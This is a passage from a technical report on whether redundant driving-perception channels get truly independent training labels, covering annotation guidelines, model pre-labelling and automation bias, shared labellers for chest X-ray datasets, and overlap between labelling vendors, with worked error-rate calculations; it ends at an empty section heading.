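Comparing different instructions on the same images gives some idea of how many errors come from the instructions. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, did this with video frames from keyhole surgery in which annotators had to outline the surgical instruments. Four annotation companies and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled the same frames under three versions of the instructions:

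- **Short text:** 168 words, with definitions and typical examples.
- **Longer text:** 446 words, with counterexamples and some rare cases.
- **Longer text with pictures:** 961 words, with images of the difficult cases.

Each annotator worked with only one version. The whole study covered 57,648 segmentation masks from 216 company annotators and 708 Mechanical Turk workers. At the companies, 34 quality checkers reviewed the annotations and changed those they considered wrong. The table gives the share of images with a severe error, meaning at least one missed or invented instrument, before and after this check.

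| Company | Short text | Longer text | Longer text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
| 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

Before checking, all four companies had a rate 5 to 9 percentage points lower with pictures than with the short text. The same group's earlier analysis covered 14,040 images annotated by 156 company annotators and the 708 Mechanical Turk workers, without the checking stage. In that analysis, the odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times the odds with the short text. The longer text alone made no statistically significant difference, although professional annotators in the group's survey had expected fuller descriptions to help.

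The longer text told annotators that flexible tubes, needles and metal clips do not count as instruments, which the short text had not mentioned. Yet severe errors rose at two companies and fell at the other two, so adding a sentence to a guideline may not fix an error in it. If the result carries over to driving data, a guideline probably needs a picture of a wheelchair user with the correct box as well as a written rule.

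The companies worked separately and all improved when the instructions changed, so the original instructions probably caused some of the errors at each company. This does not show that the companies made the same errors, because the pictures may also have prevented slips, which could have occurred on different images at each company.

Checking reduced errors less than the pictures did. With the short text, the average severe-error rate across the four companies stayed at about 20%, and Company 2's rate rose by six percentage points. With either of the longer versions, checking reduced errors at two companies and left the other two unchanged. Checkers who changed more images did not always produce better labels. Company 1's checkers changed about one image in three and Company 4's about one in ten, yet Company 4 delivered better labels under both longer versions.

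The checkers had access to the same instructions as the annotators, so they had little reason to change a label that followed a wrong rule. They were more likely to improve labels on images in which instruments were dark, overlapping or partly hidden, because annotators could easily make mistakes there.

The choice of workforce affected slips more clearly. About 20% of the Mechanical Turk annotations were spam, submitted without a proper attempt at the task, while the companies delivered none. These results come from one surgical dataset, so the percentages should not be applied to pedestrian annotation.

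Examples in the instructions can also create a common error. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language benchmarks with questions written by crowdworkers. On average, 73% of a benchmark's instruction examples followed one dominant word pattern, and about 61% of its questions repeated it. In one benchmark about the duration of events, every example contained "how long", as did 87.6% of the questions. In two benchmarks, crowdworkers used the dominant pattern much less often when they had seen no examples.

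The pattern was about as common in the test sets (62%) as in the training sets (59%), so an ordinary test would not have exposed it. When Parmar and colleagues trained smaller models only on questions with the pattern, the models scored an average of 55.9 on test questions that had it and 42.2 on those that did not. The gap was narrower for larger models, which scored 54.5 and 50.

Writing questions is different from drawing boxes, and the surgical study found that pictures improved labels overall. But a guideline that shows only walking pedestrians might still lead every team to look for people who are walking. Parmar and colleagues recommend giving each annotator a different random sample from a growing pool of examples. Similarly, giving two teams different pictures for the same rules would be an inexpensive way to make their mistakes a little less alike.

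### The missing measurement

Measuring the overlap directly would require having two teams label the same items under one guideline, then counting the items that both got wrong against a more reliable reference. No such measurement was found for driving data, though one may exist. The surgical data would allow a similar measurement, because each company labelled the same frames several times under each version of the instructions. The published results give error rates for each company, but not how often two companies missed the same instrument.

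For road scenes, the nearest substitute is the relabelling of the driving dataset KITTI in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Expert reviewers found that the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and the new ones 11.6%. If the omissions were independent, 4.8% of objects would be missing from both sets. If every object missing from the new labels was missing from the original ones too, the overlap would be 11.6%. Miss rates of 41.5% and 11.6% are compatible with either overlap, or with none.

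Even a joint count would not settle the question, because the two teams followed different rules. The original KITTI labels exclude some areas as "don't care" regions, whereas the new team had to mark every visible object. So part of the 41.5% reflects deliberate omissions, which are errors only under the new rule.

### Two independently written guidelines

How much it helps to have different people write a separate guideline for each team depends on how many errors the two guidelines still have in common. With g = 1% for each guideline and e = 2% for each team:

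| Guideline errors that both guidelines share | Both teams wrong |
|---|---|
| All | 1.04% |
| Half | 0.56% |
| One tenth | 0.18% |
| None | 0.08% |

Guidelines written by different people could easily have the same gaps. The writers may start from the same description of the operational design domain or copy their classes from the same public dataset, and none of them can write a rule for something nobody has foreseen. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends that experts in the field define and validate annotation instructions. Using different experts for each guideline would probably make shared gaps less likely, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

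Using two guidelines also makes some errors visible. If the guidelines have no errors in common, the teams disagree on about 5.8% of items, compared with 3.9% under a single guideline. The additional disagreements involve recognisable kinds of object, such as wheelchair users whom only one team labels, so a reviewer may notice the pattern.

A drawback of using separate teams is that they will also disagree where neither is wrong. The KITTI relabelling shows how large this effect can be. RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original labels, had an average precision of 78.5% when scored against those labels and 27.3% against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a detector that can look for objects named in text, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%, so the new labels did not lower every model's score. Much of the difference between the label sets concerned small or uncertain objects. The boxes missing from the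 original labels amounted to 57.4% of the original number, but only 2.4% when counting just clearly identifiable objects at least 40 pixels high.

Several methods reconcile labels made under different rules. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) transfers labels from several datasets into the classes and box conventions of one target dataset. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) combines labels from annotators who used different sets of classes, if the analyst knows which set each annotator used. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) scores detectors on a second dataset twice, once using only the shared classes and once after matching each predicted class to the target class with the most similar name. Comparing the two scores helps to distinguish a mismatch in class names from a real failure to detect objects.

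Fully reconciling the two label sets would partly defeat the purpose of having redundant channels. If a developer uses one model to convert both sets to one standard, both channels depend on that standard and are exposed to the model's errors. The developer should therefore standardise only what the vehicle needs the channels to have in common, which depends on how it combines them.

If a vehicle brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, the channels need common coordinates and a common definition of what lies in the vehicle's path, but they can use different class names. One guideline could class a wheelchair user as a pedestrian and the other could use a separate class, and the vehicle would brake in both cases.

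A vehicle that compares the channels' boxes needs more agreement between the guidelines. Suppose a parked car hides 60% of a pedestrian, and one guideline asks for a box around the visible part while the other asks for a box around the whole body. Even if both networks are perfect, their boxes will have an overlap of only 0.4. A system that requires an overlap of 0.5 would treat them as two objects, and one that interprets disagreement as a fault might raise an alarm. The developer could prescribe the box convention and leave the class definitions, examples and hard cases to the separate writers, but any mistake in the convention would still affect both channels.

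A developer who cannot afford two complete label sets could audit the first guideline by applying the second to a sample. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, a sample of 5,000 pedestrians would contain about five wheelchair users. With a slip rate of 2% for each team, slips would also cause nearly 200 disagreements, and a reviewer would have to pick out the five disagreements about wheelchair users from among them.

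## What happens when a model drafts the labels?

Two annotation teams can share a drafting model as well as a guideline. A model's draft label is called a pre-label if a person checks or corrects it, and an auto-label if it goes into the training data without a person checking each item. Either way, an object that the model misses may be missing from both channels' training data, even if the two teams never communicate.

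*An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) says that the annotation industry has widely adopted pre-labels. The review *State of abdominal CT datasets* found that people labelled 60% of these datasets by hand and corrected AI drafts for another 35%, while AI alone labelled the rest.

### Three workflows

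When annotators correct pre-labels, a model trained on earlier data first proposes boxes and classes for a new recording. An annotator sees them drawn on the image, adjusts or deletes the wrong ones, and adds any that are missing. *VRSO* (2024), a paper on labelling static objects such as road signs, cites a speed of 3.7 seconds per three-dimensional box for annotators helped by a detector. At that speed, the 12 million boxes in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public driving dataset, would take one annotator about 1,541 eight-hour days.

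A drafting model can propose labels only for the classes it was trained on. The network that pre-labelled *DriveOSS* (2026), a driving dataset that includes unexpected road hazards, had no class for these hazards, so annotators had to find and label all of them by hand.

**Auto-labelling recorded drives.** A detector in a moving car has only past and present sensor data, but an offline model can also use what the sensors recorded later. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) describes an early system of this kind for lidar, which works roughly as follows:

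1. A detector finds objects in each frame, with the help of neighbouring frames.
2. A tracker links the detections that belong to the same object.
3. Software collects the laser points that hit the object over the whole recording.
4. A second model uses these points to estimate the object's size, position and heading in each frame.

A car that is barely visible in one frame can therefore get an accurate box from frames in which it was closer. But the second model refines only what the detector has found, so if the detector never detects a wheelchair user, there is no track to refine. Mistakes also spread along a track, so one wrong class in a 20-second recording at ten frames a second produces 200 wrong labels.

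**Retraining on reviewed drafts.** The developer trains a new model on the corrected labels and uses it to draft the next batch. To outline objects, developers often start with a general segmentation model. In *A CT Dataset with RECIST Measurements and Comprehensive Segmentation Masks*, a junior doctor placed a box around each tumour and the model MedSAM drafted its outline. Junior doctors corrected the outline, and experienced radiologists finalised it.

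Developers can also replace the drafting model partway through a labelling project. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a project to relabel the ImageNet photograph collection. In a second pass, annotators revisit their labels and can consult predictions from newer multimodal language models, while a segmentation model, SAM 3, marks where the objects are.

### Better datasets, less independence

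Suppose two teams label the same objects without seeing a model's draft, and each independently misses 3% of them. Then 0.03² = 0.09% of the objects are missing from both datasets.

Now suppose one model drafts the labels for both datasets and misses 10% of objects, and each team's reviewers restore 80% of those. Each dataset then lacks labels for only 2% of objects, fewer than before. But the model misses an object and neither team restores it in 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4% of cases, and those objects are unlabelled in both datasets.

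| Labelling of the two datasets | Missing from each | Missing from both |
|---|---|---|
| Two blind teams | 3% | 0.09% |
| One drafting model, reviewers overlook objects independently | 2% | 0.4% |
| One drafting model, reviewers overlook the same objects | 2% | 2% |
| One team blind, the other correcting drafts | 3% and 2% | 0.06% |

Sharing the drafting model makes joint omissions more than four times as common, or 22 times as common if the reviewers overlook the same objects. The last row is optimistic because it is calculated as if the blind team's misses were independent of the model's, and some objects are hard for both.

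With these numbers, drafting improves each dataset if reviewers restore more than 70% of the model's misses, but it reduces joint omissions only if they restore more than about 90.5%. Between those two values, a developer who checks each dataset separately would conclude that drafting had helped, although it had made the pair less safe.

The difference is proportionally smaller if both teams' guidelines share an error. If the guidelines exclude 1% of objects, about 1.09% of objects are missing from both datasets with blind labelling, and about 1.40% with a shared drafting model and independent reviewers.

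### How closely people follow a draft

The restoration rate of 80% is an assumption, and experiments suggest that the real rate depends on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of the errors in digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the annotation rules.

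A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Whether the first three drafts were all right or all wrong also made no difference. Participants rejected fewer drafts when they had to type in the correct value after each rejection. Those with a favourable view of AI let more errors through.

Everyone in this experiment saw drafts, so it does not show how well people would have done without them. Finding an omission may also be harder than checking a figure, because an overlooked pedestrian has no box to draw the reviewer's attention.

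*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) included a control group that saw no model suggestions. Its 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to quotes from community conversations, with five workers per quote. Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed for the main dataset. When workers saw the proposals, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

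The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, was 0.47 against the unaided workers' labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons. The themes are subjective, so the shift does not prove that the workers who saw suggestions made more mistakes, but it does make their agreement with GPT-4 weak evidence that GPT-4 was right.

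Drafts may not save time. Schroeder and colleagues found no speed-up, but in an experiment by Gutiérrez and colleagues, pre-labels cut the time needed to mark events in videos by 35% for 13 of the 18 volunteers.

In medical imaging, drafts often improve people's work. In *Automated segmentation of brain metastases with deep learning*, ten doctors outlined tumours with and without an AI draft. The median overlap with the reference outline rose from 0.87 to 0.92 with the draft. Without it, senior doctors were more accurate than junior ones (0.88 against 0.86), but both groups reached 0.92 with it. The draft made each doctor more accurate, but it also reduced the variety between doctors.

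Agreement can also rise without the labels becoming more accurate, because two labels that start from the same draft will tend to match even where the draft is wrong. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* measured how closely a doctor's outlines from two sessions matched. For one doctor, the overlap between the two bladder outlines rose from 0.92 when drawn by hand to 0.98 when adjusted from an AI draft. The paper's full title includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

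How much a draft appears to help can also depend on the labels used for scoring. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a classifier. The X-rays came from a public repository, and the classifier had been trained on other labelled images from it. Measured against the repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the classifier's help. On the 27 images that a separate panel of radiologists considered clear, accuracy against the panel's labels rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Most of the apparent benefit came from the other 23 images. The panel members often disagreed with one another, so their labels can't be treated as the truth either.

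For road scenes, the evidence is mixed. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* compared class labels from annotators who saw a proposed class with labels from those who did not. Seeing the proposal raised the proposed class's average share of the answers by 6.1 percentage points for Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, but lowered it by 1.8 points for KITTI. For kitchen objects in everyday photographs, the increase was 16.8 points. These proposals came from other annotators rather than a model, and the comparison does not cover missing objects. However, one of the automotive specialists interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues described annotators who trusted their tools too much and "rubber-stamped" the labels.

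### When a model learns from its own drafts

In the retraining workflow, omissions that reviewers leave in one batch can become omissions in the next draft. Let r be the share of objects missing from the training labels, b the share that the model would miss even with complete labels, and c the share of its misses that reviewers restore. If the model also learns to miss the objects that its training labels lack, it misses b + r of the next batch, and the share that remains missing after review is

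**r(next) = (1 − c)(b + r).**

The loop settles when r stops changing. Setting r(next) equal to r gives r = (1−c)b/c. For b = 10% and a first model trained on complete labels:

| Labels missing after | Reviewers restore 80% | Reviewers restore 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2% | 5% |
| Round 2 | 2.4% | 7.5% |
| Round 3 | 2.48% | 8.75% |
| Many rounds | 2.5% | 10% |

The first dataset affects how quickly the loop settles but not where it settles. Good review therefore gradually corrects a poor first dataset, but if review is poor, the benefit of careful hand-labelling is only temporary.

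An average value of c can hide large differences between kinds of object. If reviewers restored omissions as often as Beck's participants caught errors, the share missing would settle at 2.2% for the kind they caught 82% of the time and at 22% for the kind they caught 31% of the time. The value of c could be close to zero for wheelchair users if the guideline does not mention them, and the share missing would then grow in every round.

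The equation simplifies in several ways:

- It adds b and r as if no object belonged to both groups. Replacing b + r with b + r − br lowers the two limits in the table from 2.5% to 2.4% and from 10% to 9.1%.
- It assumes that the model misses exactly the share of objects that the labels lack. This overstates the effect of scattered omissions and may understate the effect when most labels are missing for one recognisable kind of object.
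- It assumes that each new batch replaces all the old labels. Keeping a hand-labelled set in the training data would weaken the loop.
- It keeps b and c constant. A larger dataset could lower b, while reviewers who come to trust the drafts could lower c.

### One labeller for two collections of chest X-rays

CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford in California, and MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 from a hospital in Boston. The two datasets seem separate, but according to *VisualCheXbert* (2021), the same automatic program, the CheXpert labeller, labelled both.

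The program reads the radiologist's written report, not the image. It searches for phrases that mention any of a fixed set of conditions, uses rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and combines the results. A condition the report does not mention gets a blank label. If a developer trained one channel on each dataset, their training data would come from different patients, hospitals and radiologists, but any phrase the program misread could produce the same wrong label in both datasets.

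The labels seem to contain many similar errors. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts each reviewed 120 cases from each dataset. At least one of them disagreed with the label in 71 cases from MIMIC-CXR and 70 from CheXpert. In most of the MIMIC-CXR cases, the original report supported the expert, which suggests that the error arose when software turned the report into a label. The paper gives misread negations as an example and found similar patterns across conditions in the two datasets. It did not test whether models trained on the two datasets fail on the same patients, so the case shows a shared cause but not how large its effect is.

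A second labeller provided only a partial check. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) reports that the database's developers also ran a program called NegBio and marked the cases where it disagreed with the CheXpert labeller. The comparison could reveal that one program had misread a negation. But the developers gave NegBio the CheXpert labeller's list of phrases, so both programs would miss any phrase that was not on it.

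Replacing the rules with a neural network does not guarantee independence either. In *CheXbert* (2020), a network trained on the CheXpert labeller's output reproduced that output with an F1 score of 0.977. Further training on radiologists' labels corrected some of the errors. The paper lists reports on which the labeller and a network trained only on its output made the same mistake, and others that only the labeller got wrong.

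Taking labels from reports is another shared weakness. *CheXpert* (2019) describes a test of the labeller on 1,000 human-annotated reports, which could not reveal a condition that the radiologist had left out. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels taken from images and from reports for 650 cases. The final image labels record fluid around the lungs in 20.9% of the cases, while annotators who read the reports recorded it in about 14%. Even a labeller that read every report perfectly would probably leave such gaps in both datasets.

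### Blind samples, different models and planted errors

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample without seeing the draft, then compare their labels with the reviewed draft. If the reviewed draft omits 2% of the objects in a sample of 10,000 (200 objects), annotators who miss 3% would find about 194 of them, provided their misses are independent of the draft's. However, such a sample would contain few wheelchair users, and annotators following the same guideline would probably leave them out too.

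The CT dataset drafted with MedSAM includes a stricter version of this precaution. Two expert radiologists labelled its entire test set from scratch, so the drafts could not influence the labels used for scoring. Baltay and colleagues used a less laborious alternative, an interface that recorded each student's own diagnosis before displaying the classifier's. A developer who keeps both answers can see how often the draft changed people's minds. The change is not always for the worse. When GPT-4o disagreed with annotators on difficult ImageNet images, the annotators accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time.

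Using different drafting models helps to the extent that they miss different objects. Suppose two models each miss 10% of objects, and each model's reviewers independently restore 80% of the objects it missed. If the models' misses are independent, 0.04% of objects are missing from both datasets. If the models share half their misses, the figure is 0.2%, still about twice the rate for two blind teams. To match the blind teams, the models could miss at most 2.25% of objects in common.

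Models from different companies may resemble each other more than that. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with unaided human workers. Llama had an F1 score of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, but against the workers' labels Llama scored 0.44 and GPT-4 scored 0.47. That result concerns subjective themes in text, and two object detectors might overlap less.

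Planting known errors measures how well reviewers catch mistakes. A developer could delete correct boxes from a draft and count how many the reviewers put back. *Hard or Mislabeled?* shows how to use such a test when estimating the share of wrong labels in a dataset. If an annotator passes a share f of wrong labels as correct and never rejects a correct one, then

**true share of wrong labels = observed share / (1 − f).**

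In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the annotator, who saw no model output, accepted 29% of the planted wrong labels. At that rate, an observed error rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of about 14%. But the 29% figure is based on only 14 wrong labels checked by one annotator, and its 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 58%.

Planted errors also need to resemble the model's real ones. Deleting boxes around clearly visible pedestrians would probably overstate how many of the model's errors annotators catch, because those omissions are easy to spot. Beck's participants similarly caught far more wrong digits than misapplied rules. Planted errors also can't include kinds that nobody has thought of.

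Developers can check labels against physical measurements instead of relying on annotators for the right answer. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) tested lidar labels on a reference vehicle whose size and position were precisely known. On the stricter of two tests of three-dimensional overlap, manual labels had an average precision of 67.6% and the best automatic labels 50.8%, so neither set would have been a fully reliable standard for judging the other. A developer could record a person in a wheelchair at known positions and check whether the drafting model, the reviewers of its draft and a team that hasn't seen the draft each draw a box around the person.

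## Do two labelling vendors mean two workforces?

A developer who wants separately labelled data for two channels can hire two labelling vendors, but some people may work for both. A vendor with a large workforce will rarely give an item to the person who labelled it for the other vendor. A training course or drafting tool that both vendors use is a bigger problem than shared workers, since it can affect every label.

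### Vendors of language-model data

The labelling companies that have raised the most money recently sell data for language models. Their workers write tasks and example answers, or rate a model's answers.

Scale AI is the best-known labelling vendor. Meta bought 49% of it for $14.3 billion in June 2025, according to Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. The stake carries no votes and valued Scale at over $29 billion, according to News Anyway's *Alexandr Wang* (2026), which draws partly on CNBC's reporting. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI laboratory, but Scale AI (2026) still described him as chairman of its board when announcing a new chief executive in July 2026. Scale claims on its website, in *Reliable AI Systems for Critical Decisions*, to supply 90% of the world's leading developers of generative AI. It is also moving away from labelling.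 Its applications business should overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Dina (2026) in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*.

Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals as contractors. It raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion in November 2026, its chief executive announced (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The Information reported that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026 (relayed by 茄子, 2026, in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

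Two language models from competing laboratories may therefore have learned from the same people. Mercor presents this as an advantage. Foody writes that laboratories and other businesses "draw on the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure". Someone who used one laboratory's model to check another's could not assume that the two models' training data came from separate sources.

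Some vendors sell the same data to more than one customer. Micro1 can do this with part of what it produces, and its gross margin on these ready-made datasets is 80–90%, according to Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch. Models trained on the same purchased dataset share its accidental errors as well as its systematic ones, as do two channels that share a label file.

Surge AI, a rival, relies on expert contractors. Edwin Chen founded it in 2020 with about $2 million of his savings, according to VietTimes' *Tỷ phú kín tiếng với triết lý “nuôi dạy AI”*. Snorkel AI, which raised $350 million in September 2026, sells finished datasets. It told Reuters that it combines tens of thousands of specialists with thousands of AI models and agents that help create and check the data.

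Large customers can also do the labelling themselves. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta drafted engineers in that unit to label data.

### Vendors of driving data

Companies have outsourced the labelling of driving data for longer, and less information about the customers is public. The most detailed account is still Florian Schmidt's *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data* (2019). Schmidt, a professor of design in Dresden, interviewed five workers and the heads of six labelling platforms in 2018, and logged in to some platforms as a worker to observe them.

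Car makers needed more accurate labels than general marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk could deliver. Specialist companies therefore guaranteed at least 99% accuracy and took over selecting and training workers, providing the software and checking the labels. Several of them used one name with customers and another with workers. Workers knew Mighty AI as Spare5, for example, and Scale as Remotasks.

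Schmidt estimated where the platforms' workers lived, mostly from visits to their websites:

| Platform in 2018 | Main workforce |
|---|---|
| Spare5 (Mighty AI) | About 75% from Venezuela |
| Hive Work (Hive) | From Venezuela, rising from 55% to 75% during the year |
| Remotasks (Scale) | 31% from the Philippines, 31% from India |
| Playment | India |
| Crowd Guru | Almost entirely Germany |
| understand.ai | German students and a service provider in India |

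A customer that hired Mighty AI and Hive would have drawn twice on the same group of Venezuelan workers, while one that hired Playment and Crowd Guru would have had two workforces with almost no overlap. These figures are too old to guide a choice of vendor now, but they show that whether two vendors provide separate workforces depends on which two a customer picks.

Two vendor names can also belong to one company. Appen owned Figure Eight by the time of the study, so a buyer who hired both would have been hiring a single company. Appen and Samasource (now Sama) were among the older firms moving into AI training data. Samasource employed people at its own sites instead of using freelancers.

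Scale AI sells annotation of images, lidar and radar data as well as human feedback for language models, according to its careers page.

Scale has also labelled more than one public driving dataset. The acknowledgements of the nuScenes paper name Scale as the dataset's annotator, and Scale published PandaSet with the lidar maker Hesai. A developer could train one channel on each dataset and believe the labels came from separate sources, although one vendor had produced both sets.

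### Freelancers and subcontractors

Venezuelan workers are the clearest documented case of overlap. Schmidt estimated that at least 200,000 people in Venezuela were looking for work on Spare5 and Hive Work during the country's economic collapse. There was too little work for all of them, so they moved back and forth between the two platforms. Schmidt based his account of this movement on interviews and did not count how many people had worked for both.

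Most of the five workers he interviewed had used other platforms. The three from Venezuela had recruited and trained friends and relatives. So a habit such as drawing boxes too small could spread to other platforms and to people who had never taken the same official course.

It is harder to say how common such overlap is now. Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026) summarises the Guardian's interviews with ten people who worked for Outlier, a platform that Scale uses to recruit tens of thousands of freelancers. Most did the tasks alongside another job, so they were evidently free to take other work, but the article does not report whether any also labelled data for a competitor.

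Two vendors could also share annotators through subcontracting. Some of the 2018 platforms passed work on to outsourcing firms in developing countries, which train and employ people at their own offices. *Micro-work, Artificial Intelligence and the Automotive Industry* (Tubaro and Casilli, 2019) likewise describes labelling as part of the car industry's long supply chains. If two vendors passed a customer's work to the same outsourcing firm, one group of annotators might do all of it, with the same trainers and supervisors. Neither study reports such a case, though nothing in this kind of supply chain would prevent one.

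### How often does an item reach the same person twice?

Suppose two vendors each have 500 annotators, and 250 people work for both. Each vendor gives an item to one of its annotators at random. For any one of the shared workers, the chance of getting the item from both vendors is 1/500 × 1/500. Adding this up over the 250 shared workers gives

**P(same person) = shared workers / (size of pool 1 × size of pool 2) = 250 / 250,000 = 0.001.**

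So although half of each workforce is shared, only one item in a thousand reaches the same person twice.

Suppose annotators mislabel 2% of items, and a person who sees the same item twice always gives the same answer. If q is the chance that an item reaches the same person twice, both labels are wrong with probability (1 − q) × 0.02² + q × 0.02. Shared annotators therefore add an error correlation of q.

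| Annotators at each vendor | Working for both | Same person twice (q) | Both labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.040% |
| 500 | 250 | 0.001 | 0.042% |
| 50 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.06% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.14% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.35% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.02% |

The effect is negligible in large pools of workers but not in small ones, and vendors do create small pools. In 2018, workers had to qualify for the harder tasks, and Mighty AI directed new kinds of task to preselected groups so that they would learn faster. A vendor might have only a handful of people who can label objects such as unusual vehicles in lidar data. If the same specialists work for both vendors, the labels for the rarest objects would be the least independent.

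Uneven workloads have a similar effect. Suppose 20 of the 250 shared workers do half the work at each vendor, and everyone else splits the rest equally. The chance that an item reaches the same person twice rises from 0.001 to about 0.013.

When two channels learn from different recordings, as they often do, no item goes to both vendors, and common labelling errors depend on whether the annotators have the same habits. Large pools with no workers in common can still have similar habits on average. If 30% of all annotators leave wheelchair users unlabelled, the share in each of two separate pools of 500 would be about 30%, give or take two percentage points. If only five people work on a queue, the share could be anything from none to all of them, so it matters much more whether the two vendors use the same five.

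### Courses, tools and rules

Two vendors can share four things, which do not affect the same number of labels:

| What they share | How it can happen | Which labels it affects |
|---|---|---|
| People | Freelancers use both platforms | Items that reach the same person, or someone with the same habit |
| Onboarding course | One subcontractor trains both teams, or the customer supplies the course | Every item of a kind that the course teaches wrongly |
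| Tools, including a drafting model | Both vendors use the same public model, or the customer's software | Every object that the model tends to miss |
| Guideline | The customer gives both vendors the same rules | Every item that the rules get wrong |

In the example with 500 annotators, sharing half the workforce raised the joint error rate by about 0.002 percentage points. A shared course would raise it by the same amount if it taught the wrong label for one item in 50,000. If it taught the wrong label for 1% of items, the increase would be about 500 times as large.

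A second vendor therefore helps mainly if it uses its own training course and tools. This was usually the case in 2018, when the specialist platforms built their own software and ran their own training. Workers who switched platforms lost their qualifications and some of their skill with the tools.

That software already included drafting models, to cut costs. Scale charged $6.40 to label every pixel of an image, which could take a person up to two hours without AI. Schmidt describes tools that drafted the outlines and then directed the annotator to the areas where the software's confidence was lowest. Such tools save time, but they may lead annotators to overlook high-confidence mistakes. If the model labels a wheelchair user as background with high confidence, the tool will direct the annotator elsewhere.

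A second vendor does nothing about guideline errors if both vendors receive the same guideline.

### The case for a single vendor

Using one vendor has advantages that a count of shared causes leaves out. Its annotators can gain experience with the customer's data over several years, and all their questions about unclear cases go to one place. The labels are probably more consistent, and an auditor has only one chain of subcontractors to follow.

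One vendor can still provide two teams that don't see each other's labels. Their slips would be about as independent as those of two companies, but they would share the vendor's course and tools. Suppose the guideline gets 1% of items wrong, each vendor's course and tools get another 0.5% wrong, and each team slips on 2% of the rest. If two vendors' courses and tools fail on unrelated items, the results are:

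| Arrangement | Both label sets wrong |
|---|---|
| Two vendors | 1.06% |
| One vendor with two teams | 1.54% |
| One vendor with two teams, after half the guideline errors are fixed | 1.04% |

In this invented case, a single vendor is better only if working with it leads the customer to fix about half the guideline's errors. That seems possible with a good vendor, but a second vendor's annotators might be the ones who ask about wheelchair users.

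Depending on one vendor also carries a commercial risk. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Meta indefinitely suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in late March 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. If a car maker had to drop its only vendor, labelling for both channels would stop at once.

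### What outsiders cannot find out

Schmidt originally set out to learn which car companies used which labelling platforms, but could not because the platforms had signed strict non-disclosure agreements. He could tell that German car makers were important customers only because many of the images workers labelled came from the streets around the companies' headquarters. Press reports now name the main customers of language-model vendors, but there seems to be no comparable public list for driving data.

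We found no published count of the workers that any two current vendors share, and no public record of which vendors share subcontractors, courses or drafting models. Customers may not know either, because the specialist platforms gave them no direct contact with workers.

The vendors know whom they pay, so two vendors could give an auditor scrambled identifiers for their workers and the number of items each person labelled. The auditor could then calculate q for every queue. The lists would omit workers paid by a subcontractor unless the subcontractor also took part.

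## What do the public driving datasets all leave out?

Two labelling vendors cannot label an object that nobody recorded, even if they use separate workers, training courses and tools. A developer might train one channel on nuScenes and the other on Waymo Open, which have different cars, cities and annotators. But if both datasets lack people in wheelchairs, neither channel can learn from this data what a person in a wheelchair looks like.

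### Ten datasets and their gaps

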